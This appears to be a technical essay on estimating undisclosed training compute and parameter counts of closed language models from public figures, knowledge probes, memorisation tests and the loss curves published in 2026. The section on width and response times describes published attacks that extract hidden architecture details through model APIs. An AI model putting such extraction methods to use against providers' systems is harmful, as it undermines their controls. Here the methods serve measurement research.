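| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmarks | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmarks | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmarks | Low-precision |
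| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmarks | Low-precision |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Hardware, duration and company statements | High-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Cost | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Apparently benchmarks | Low-precision |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, duration and company statements | High-precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with earlier models | Speculative |
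| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier models | Speculative |

Epoch's documentation gives 90% intervals for a similar set of labels. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, although the list labels the same figure low-precision. For o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list gives no number, only a judgment that each probably used more than 10^25 FLOP.

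Two methods can give very different estimates for the same model. The table lists 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit numbers and 30 to 50% utilization, that is 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the low end of this range is above the table's figure, and the middle, about 2.5 × 10^26, is four times as large.

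The choice between the two estimates could reverse a conclusion about returns. GPT-4.5 used about 3 times GPT-4's compute by the table's figure and 12 times by the hardware estimate. With a scaling exponent of 0.18, reducible loss should have fallen by 18% or 36% respectively. A fall of 25% would therefore be better than the trend if the table's figure is right, but worse if the hardware estimate is. The hardware estimate is better here because it doesn't depend on how well the model performed.

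Public figures for newer models are sparser. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. In October 2026, the New York Times put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). McCandlish stated that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this total includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter there points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more because McCandlish said only "most".

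The industry trend is a poor guide to how much compute a particular model used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would be a 56-fold increase over two and a half years. But most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), and the models with the most compute were often not the best ones.

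### Company totals and single models

Outsiders know more about companies' total computing capacity than about individual training runs, because data centers are hard to hide and companies disclose their power use or spending. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so 100 megawatts can power about 69,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies this approach to whole companies. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic's power capacity was about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's.

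A developer's computing capacity gives only a very loose upper bound on the compute used in any one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025. If Anthropic had used all of them for one 90-day run at 35% utilization, the run would have taken about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 30 times what most of its 2026 models took. Knowing which data center a developer used would not help much either. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center could already do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month by late 2025.

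Much of a company's compute goes to serving users. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D. Most R&D compute spending goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher than their shares of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

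Correcting for this would be simple if the share of a company's compute used to train a given model were constant, but it varies between companies and probably over time. A company's total can rise while the training compute of its newest model falls. Epoch thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's research and development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Using the company total in place of C would put the two models in the wrong order.

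A developer's total spending on compute can far exceed the cost of a single training run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million, or 1.6% of that amount.

Even an accurate estimate of a model's total training compute can include too much, because a base model's loss depends only on pretraining compute. This hardly mattered until about September 2024, since most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. But suppose pretraining compute grows tenfold while reinforcement learning compute rises from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%, so that total compute grows 20-fold. An outsider who plots base-model loss against total compute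 would then estimate a scaling exponent of 0.14 when the true exponent is 0.18.

When a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller one's. Epoch raises this question but does not answer it. The question does not arise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

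### Errors in compute ratios

Returns depend on the ratio between two models' compute, so an error in either compute estimate affects the result. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two either way, a true tenfold ratio could appear as anything from 2.5 to 40. The formula for the exponent from two models, g = ln R / ln k, could then give anything from 0.45 down to 0.11 for a true exponent of 0.18, even with the floor and both losses known exactly.

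Those are the extremes. If the factor of two is a 90% interval and the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio is about 3.8 to 27. With two of Epoch's "likely" estimates, each within a factor of 10, the interval is 0.4 to 260, so an outsider could not be confident which model used more compute.

Errors shared by two compute estimates distort their ratio much less than independent errors do. If an analyst assumes 40% utilization for both models and the true figure was 30% for both, each estimate is a third too high, but the error cancels in the ratio. Denain and Wu treat utilization and rental prices as shared by drawing one value of each for all models in every round of their simulation. Estimating both models' compute by the same method can therefore give a more accurate ratio than using the best available estimate for each, provided the developer trained them under similar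 conditions.

### How random error flattens the slope

Even with many models, errors in compute do not average out when compute is on the horizontal axis. If the loss floor is known, the logarithm of reducible loss falls along a straight line with slope −g in x, where x is the base-10 logarithm of true compute.

Outsiders see x + e, where e is the error in their estimate. Suppose e is zero on average and unrelated to the model's true compute or its loss. The errors move points left and right without moving them up or down, so the same fall in loss is spread over a wider stretch of the axis. An ordinary least-squares fit then gives, on average,

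fitted exponent = g × λ, where λ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Statisticians call λ the attenuation factor. It is below 1 if there is any error, and collecting more models of the same kind does not bring it closer to 1.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical estimate is off by a factor of about three. If the models vary widely in compute, with a standard deviation of 1, then λ is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If they are frontier models with similar compute, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then λ is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A true exponent of 0.18 appears as 0.144 in the first group and 0.09 in the second. Someone who fitted the two groups separately would conclude that the exponent had dropped by more than a third at the frontier, even though the groups differ only in their spread of compute.

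The next table applies the formula to Epoch's 90% intervals, with the errors treated as normally distributed on a log scale. The true exponent is 0.18 throughout.

| Accuracy of the compute estimates | λ, wide spread | Fitted exponent | λ, narrow spread | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
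| Within a factor of 31 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Real frontier models may be closer together in training compute than the models in the narrow case. The twelve estimates in the earlier table have a standard deviation of 0.41, which includes estimation error. If each estimate were within a factor of 3 of the true value, λ would be about 0.5.

An error that multiplies every compute estimate by the same factor shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope, but an error that grows with compute can tilt the curve either way. Counting reinforcement learning as pretraining makes the exponent too small, as in the 20-fold example. Assuming that every run lasted 90 days makes the exponent too large if the bigger runs lasted longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training.

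Random error in compute estimates does not always bias the slope. If an analyst assigns every model in a class the average compute for that class, the true values scatter around the assigned ones. This is called Berkson error, and it makes a straight-line fit less precise without flattening it. Random error does flatten the fit when the estimates scatter around the true values. Estimating compute from benchmark scores introduces a worse error than either of these, because the error depends on the performance that the curve is supposed to explain.

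Correcting for attenuation means dividing the fitted exponent by λ, which requires knowing how large the errors are. The result is very sensitive to the assumed error size. In the narrow case, where the fitted exponent is 0.09, the corrected exponent is 0.13 if the errors are assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.4, 0.18 if it is 0.5, and 0.32 if it is 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction doubles the standard error as well as the exponent. The best evidence about the size of the errors would be two estimates of each model's compute with independent errors, which rules out two estimates from the same leak, because only the true variation would then be common to both.

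An outsider who can't measure the errors can still bound the exponent, using Frisch's result from 1934. The usual fit predicts loss from compute and gives an exponent that is too small. The reverse fit predicts compute from loss and inverts the slope. It gives the correct exponent if all the error is in compute, and one that is too large if models also scatter around the scaling law for other reasons. In the narrow case, where reducible losses typically differ from the scaling law by about 12%, the two fits give 0.09 and 0.24, and the true exponent is 0.18. The bounds fail if the developers with more compute also have better training recipes, which is likely.

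## Estimating undisclosed model size from a model's answers

Outsiders without a reliable leak can try to estimate a closed model's size, N, by questioning it. Larger models recall more obscure facts and reproduce more text word for word. Researchers measure how recall increases with size in open models, then use that relationship to estimate the size of closed ones. Two such methods appeared in the spring of 2026. They can distinguish a small model from a very large one, but their estimates for several well-known models differ by a factor of ten or more. They are also a poor basis for judging returns to scale, because they rely on an assumed scaling relationship.

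### Why recall depends on size

A model that has learned to add can add numbers it has never seen, but it has to store the year in which Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810), because no rule gives that year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) calls such facts incompressible and cites experiments in which language models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. Picking one year out of the last five centuries takes about 9 bits, or the storage of two to five parameters. Models tend to retain facts that appear often in their training text and miss the rare ones, so the rarest facts a model knows are a clue to its size.

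We can infer almost nothing about a particular model's size from the storage limit alone. At 2 bits per parameter, 1,400 founding years would fit into about 6,300 parameters. To estimate from a quiz that a model has trillions of parameters, we have to assume that the questions are a fair sample of everything the model has stored, and that closed models devote about the same share of their capacity to such facts as open models do.

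### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li first posted his paper in April 2026 and has since revised it. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, since a model can't write good questions about facts it hasn't learned. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database. In a further 345, the model being tested must name a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. The rest are mostly handwritten.

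Six "landmark" models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine each question's tier. For example, a question goes into the third tier if the third landmark (32 billion parameters) gets it right and the second (7.6 billion) does not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer, such as which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark answered them correctly and a larger one did not.

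Another language model grades the answers. A correct answer earns one point, naming a researcher's field without supporting detail earns half a point, and a wrong answer or refusal earns nothing. A model's score, A, is the average of its seven tier scores, calculated after Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions.

He then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

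A = 0.242 + 0.159·log₁₀ N

N is the total number of parameters, in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores, partly because the models span a wide range of sizes. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total size accounts for 67% and active size for 41%.

Solving for N gives the estimate for a closed model:

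N = 10^((A − 0.242)/0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which implies 4.7 trillion parameters. Li applied the formula to 97 closed models and estimated 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5, 3.0 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 2 trillion each for GPT-4.1, o3 and Grok-4. He excluded the Gemini 3 family because using it as a landmark inflates its scores.

To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. Even that range may be too narrow, because very few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more, which makes the largest estimates extrapolations. Li also excluded open models that refused too many questions or that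 later training had damaged, and outsiders can't always tell whether a closed model has the same problems.

GPT-4 provides a rough outside check. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports its size as 1.8 trillion parameters. The estimate from its score of 68.6% is 620 billion, about a third of the reported size, though 1.8 trillion is just inside the 90% interval.

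### How small errors in the score grow

The score rises with the logarithm of model size, so an error of e in the score, as a fraction of the full score, multiplies the size estimate N by 10^(e/0.159).

| Error in score | Error in estimated size |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.16 times |
| 2 points | 1.3 times |
| 5 points | 2.1 times |
| 8 points | 3.2 times |
| 15 points | 8.8 times |

Errors of 15 points do occur. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 60.1% when it answered directly and 77.3% when it reasoned first. The formula estimates 181 billion parameters from the first score and 2.2 trillion from the second. The smaller V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score of 74.8% implies 1.5 trillion.

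Refusals are another large source of error. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall and 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, so the newer model's estimated size is about 22 times smaller. Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

The scoring rule matters just as much. In the first version of the paper, wrong answers lost a point, and Li's code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This floor helped small models, which guess a lot, and made the line flatter, so the same high score implied a larger size. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) removed the floor and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, which lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about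 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC warned readers not to rely on the new figure either. Li replied that his method currently "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models. The 4.7 trillion figure comes from his revision, which does not penalize wrong answers.

The line's fit to open models can't show which rule is best. Li tried five penalties, with negative tier scores raised to zero, and size accounted for 91 to 94% of the variation under all of them. Going from no penalty to the heaviest raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses, from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, and lowered the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

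### Predicting the next word of famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gives a model a few consecutive words from a famous text, such as *Hamlet* or the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. This test requires no obscure facts or graders. Nearly every developer's training data should include famous texts many times over. If so, differences in how well models remember them should mostly reflect size.

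He tested each model on fragments of 37 famous texts, using six fragment lengths from 4 to 24 words. For each text and length, he tried 100 random positions with five wordings of the prompt, and counted a position as correct if any of the five produced the right word. To separate memory from general skill at predicting text, he also tested four obscure recent works and subtracted the average accuracy on them. He kept both the raw and the adjusted accuracies, giving 2 × 37 × 6 = 444 numbers per model.

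Nikolić uses these numbers to test whether model F is larger than model G. For each text, the test averages F's lead in accuracy over the six lengths. If neither model had a real advantage, each text's lead would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test flips the signs of the 37 leads in many combinations and measures how often the total is as high as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, Nikolić counts F as larger. All six lengths of a text are flipped together because a model that learned *Hamlet* well will do better on it at every length. On pairs of open dense models, about 91% of the "larger" verdicts were correct, and the test detected 87% of the true differences.

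Nikolić also estimates size directly. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of the 444 numbers that varies most from model to model, which gives each model a single index, z. He assumes that this variation mainly reflects size. For 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the fit was

N = 41.18·e^(0.62z)

with N again in billions. When he left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

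Nikolić reports only a lower bound for closed models because they may be mixture-of-experts models. Such a model uses only part of its network for each word, so he argues that it can't store more information than a dense model of the same total size and usually stores less. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but the formula gives 198 billion. To get the lower bound, he halves the formula's estimate to allow for error, then reports either that number or the size of the largest dense model that the closed model beats in the pairwise test, whichever is higher.

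Li tested these bounds on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reports that none exceeded the true size, but at least one probably did. His bound for WizardLM-2 8x22B is 151 billion parameters, and he gives the model's size as 176 billion, or 8 times 22 billion. WizardLM-2 8x22B is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which he lists at 141 billion. Mixtral's total is less than 8 times 22 billion because its experts share some parameters.

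The assumption of equal exposure is also hard to check. Nikolić shows that the ranking of famous texts from easiest to hardest is very similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. This supports similar relative exposure, but not equal total exposure. If one developer repeated all 37 texts twice as often as the others did, the ranking would stay the same and its model would look larger than it is.

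### Where the two methods disagree

The table compares ten closed models that both researchers tested, with sizes in billions of parameters. The knowledge scores are for models answering without extended reasoning, because Nikolić also required this.

| Model | Knowledge score | Size from knowledge | Size from famous texts | Lower bound from famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1,300 | 866 | 433 |
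| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 760 | 563 | 405 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 49 | 572 | 405 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 28 | 99 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.3% | 78 | 51 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.1% | 240 | 144 | 104 |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 390 | 139 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2,200 | 122 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.1% | 500 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1,100 | 163 | 111 |

Both methods rank Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in the expected order, and their size estimates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are within a factor of two of each other. For Sonnet 4, the estimate from famous texts is nearly 12 times the other, probably mostly because of refusals. Refusals may also explain why the methods disagree about whether Haiku grew or shrank between versions 3.5 and 4.5. Nikolić attributes this disagreement to the penalty for wrong answers, but the apparent drop remains in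 Li's revised scores, which have no penalty.

The estimates for OpenAI's models are harder to explain. Knowledge questions suggest that GPT-4.1 is larger than Claude Opus 4.6, while famous texts suggest that it is seven times smaller. If GPT-4.1 is a mixture-of-experts model, its estimate from famous texts should be too low, but the worst estimate among the open models Nikolić tested was a fifth of the true size. If the estimate for GPT-4.1 were that far off, the model would have at most 610 billion parameters, just below the bottom of Li's 90% interval. At least one method therefore seems to work worse on GPT-4.1 than it did on open models. For instance, OpenAI might have trained the model not to recite books, which would lower Nikolić's estimate.

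GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have the same bound, 111 billion parameters, because that is the size of Cohere's Command A, the largest dense model that each of them beat. There are few dense models to compare with, and none between 124 and 405 billion, so models of quite different sizes can easily get the same bound. Nikolić therefore goes too far in reading the identical bounds as a sign that OpenAI stopped making its models larger.

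### Width, response times and prices

Some methods don't depend on what a model has learned. In 2024, outsiders could use one to measure a closed model's width, h, almost exactly. A language model's last layer turns a list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the lists of scores contain only h independent patterns, however many prompts a user tries. Someone who collects more than h lists can find h by counting the patterns.

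Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software send prompts to a model. The API revealed the probabilities of only the top few tokens, but it let users raise or lower any token's score, which was enough to reconstruct the full lists. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older OpenAI models, and also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Width correlates with size but doesn't determine it, since models also differ in depth. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

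Most providers now show a probability only for the token the model actually produced, and no longer let users adjust token scores. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate model size despite these restrictions. They repeatedly send prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille, that make the model's output nearly random, until the same set of tokens has appeared in response to every prompt. They then count patterns among those tokens' probabilities to estimate the model's width. From the width and the time the model takes to start responding to prompts of different lengths, they estimate its depth and total size.

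On average, the estimated width was off by 23% on 32 open models, and the estimated size was off by about 53% for models with more than 3 billion parameters. The attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $2 million at GPT-4o's 2024 price of $10 per million. Response times also depend on how a company runs its models. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* reports that the delay before the first token grows with prompt length very differently for GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models, so a relationship measured on open models may not hold for both.

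Prices and output speeds are easier to observe but harder to interpret. Larger models cost more to run and generate text more slowly on the same hardware. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very efficient setup might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. Epoch guessed that Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, assuming that Anthropic charged well above its costs. If the margin was thinner, the model could have been larger. Speed and cost also vary with the hardware, and they depend mainly on active parameters, so they are weak evidence of the total size of a mixture-of-experts model.

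### What an estimated size adds

Even an accurate estimate of N doesn't determine the number of training tokens, D, or the training compute, C. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has a trillion parameters. In open mixture-of-experts models, the active share ranges from about 4% (Qwen3-Next, with 3 billion of 80 billion) to 16% (ERNIE 4.5, with 47 billion of 300 billion). If the developer used between 10 and 40 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula, applied to active parameters, gives between 2.4 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a 16-fold range. If N is also uncertain by a factor of 3.2 either way, the range grows to more than 160-fold, which is far too wide to show whether returns are falling.

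There is a more basic problem in using these estimates to study returns. Suppose a closed model knows less than an open model of the same size would, so that its score falls short of Li's line by δ. The formula then gives

estimated N = true N × 10^(−δ/0.159)

A model with 4 trillion parameters that scores 8 points below the line would appear to have about 1.26 trillion, and plotted at that size it would lie exactly on the line. Its extra parameters added less knowledge than the trend predicted, but the size estimate is too low, which hides the shortfall. It is therefore circular to use such estimates to test whether knowledge keeps growing with size in closed models, just as it is to test for diminishing returns using compute estimates based on benchmark scores.

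Comparing a model's estimated size with its published loss is only partly circular, since the loss is measured separately. Rare facts are part of the text a model has to predict, so a disappointing pretraining run would probably both raise the loss and lower the estimated size. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, a dense model with 1.26 trillion parameters should have a loss 0.010 higher than one with 4 trillion trained on the same data. If the larger model's loss were 0.010 worse than predicted and its size were estimated at 1.26 trillion, the shortfall would go unnoticed. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because better training data could teach a model more facts and make it look larger than it is.

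Comparing two models from the same developer helps if both deviate from the line by the same amount, because the error then cancels in the ratio of their sizes. But the deviation can easily differ between versions. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8, a decline Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

Comparisons among open models avoid this circularity because their sizes are public. Li used 100 of them, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to test whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it was about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed the result for factual knowledge with several other versions of the analysis. Among open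 models, the relationship between knowledge and size has therefore been fairly stable over time. This is a good reason to estimate size from obscure facts rather than ordinary benchmarks, but it doesn't show that closed models have the same relationship.

Estimates from width and response times also avoid this circular reasoning, because they don't depend on how much a model learned. Their errors come from hardware and software, so they could provide an independent check on an estimate based on recall.

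Nikolić's lower bounds can also provide one-sided evidence that a model falls short of a scaling law. If Claude Sonnet 4 has at least 405 billion parameters, then a loss higher than the law predicts for 405 billion would be a shortfall whatever the model's true size, because the law predicts even lower loss for larger models. Poor learning would lower the bound and make the test more cautious. But unusually heavy training on famous texts could push the bound above the true size. Outsiders would also still need to know D, the amount of training data, and have a scaling law that applies to Anthropic's models and the test text.

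## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published without compute

OpenAI published the losses of its base models on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic did the same twelve days later, but neither disclosed the compute for any point on its curve. OpenAI's loss fell slowly until early 2026 and then several times faster. These losses are consistent with either good or poor returns to scale, depending on the loss floor and how fast effective compute grew.

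### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, views training a language model as training a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. He wants developers to compare perplexities and use them in shared safety standards. His chart covers 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a model OpenAI has kept internal. OpenAI tested them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase.

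overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the approximate losses that Pachocki gives for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two later milestones. The table adds the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 and converts each loss to perplexity and to the probability that the model typically gave the correct token (the geometric mean).

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
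|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| The model that began producing "groundbreaking results in mathematics" | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These losses are far below the losses of about 2 in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments because the test text is code. The floor must be lower too, but outsiders have no fit to estimate it from.

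Outsiders can't test open models on the same text because it is OpenAI's own code. Such tests would partly make up for the missing model sizes and compute. The compute used to train open models is known, so the results would show how much compute a public recipe needs to reach a loss of 0.91 or 0.76.

### The break in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham, of the nonprofit model evaluator METR, published a fit of two straight segments to loss against release date. The break date and the two slopes were chosen to bring the lines as close as possible to the points, which put the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They plotted OpenAI's internal model but did not use it in the fit.

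The multiple is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. Such a wide range is unsurprising because the fit estimates a level, two slopes and a date from about a dozen points. Some of those points may share a base model, in which case they represent fewer than a dozen training runs.

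The slow segment also averages over two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to early 2026. It hardly moved after that, and thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years newer than GPT-4, differs little from it on this measure. A fit that started with GPT-4 would probably have a flatter first segment and a sharper break.

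Release dates add another distortion, because developers release models some time after pretraining ends, and that delay can change. Suppose OpenAI finished pretraining two models twelve months apart but took four months less to release the second. The chart would show them eight months apart, making the slope between them look 1.5 times as steep. Shorter delays could account for part of the break, but hardly for a factor of seven.

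If the measurements are sound, the break does rule something out. When effective compute grows G-fold a year and the scaling law has exponent g and floor E, loss falls each year by approximately

g × ln G × (L − E)

If g and G are constant, the yearly fall in loss can only shrink, because the reducible loss L − E gets smaller as the models improve. OpenAI's yearly fall instead grew about sevenfold, so either effective compute began to grow much faster or the scaling law itself changed.

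Benchmark scores did not start improving faster at the same time. This is less surprising because models with similar loss can have different capability scores. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 with the loss curve of Anthropic's models. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, it runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Faisal also reports that Kaplan warned about comparing the two companies. Each measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the shapes of the curves can be compared but their heights cannot.

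The difference in units matters little. Suppose Anthropic's unit made every loss 1.3 times as large as OpenAI's unit would on the same text. The floor would also be 1.3 times as large, so the ratio between two models' reducible losses would stay the same, as would the exponent, the date of a break, and the ratio of the slopes before and after it.

The more serious obstacle to comparing the curves is that the companies tested on different text, since the floor and the exponent both depend on the text. Even the curves' shapes could differ for reasons unrelated to scale, for instance if one company trained its newer models on more text similar to its test text.

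In its December update, METR cautiously compared the shapes of the two companies' loss curves. As Techkoll describes the comparison, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

Anthropic's curve didn't flatten between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that OpenAI's flat years had a cause particular to OpenAI. If additional pretraining compute had stopped improving models at every lab, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. The evidence is only moderately strong, because Anthropic started from a weaker position and may have increased its effective compute faster.

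### Exponents implied by the fall from 0.91 to 0.76

The losses of GPT-4 and the mathematics model on the same text are enough to apply the bounds on the exponent. The exponent is g = ln R / ln k, where R is the ratio of the two reducible losses and k is the ratio of effective compute. With a floor of 0.3, for example, the reducible losses are 0.61 and 0.46, so R is 1.33. If the newer model had 100 times the effective compute, the exponent is 0.282/4.605, or 0.061.

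| Assumed floor | Ratio of reducible losses | Exponent if effective compute grew 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.123 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.198 | 0.099 | 0.066 |

The exponents run from about 0.03 to 0.20, nearly an eightfold range. A tenfold increase in effective compute removes 37% of the reducible loss at the highest exponent and only 6% at the lowest. More precise losses would hardly narrow this range, because rounding each loss to two decimal places changes the 0.198 exponent by at most about 7% in either direction, which is small compared with the uncertainty from the loss floor and compute.

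0.20 is not an upper limit, because the floor could be above 0.5. A floor of 0.7 would give exponents of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.18 for the three compute ratios. We can infer from the losses only that the floor is below 0.76.

Public estimates of compute point toward the last column. The New York Times put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, about 48 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If the mathematics model used a similar amount, and efficiency grew threefold a year for three years, effective compute grew about 1,300-fold. Each step is uncertain, because the Times figure may include reinforcement learning, OpenAI has not said which model reached 0.76, and estimates of efficiency growth vary enormously.

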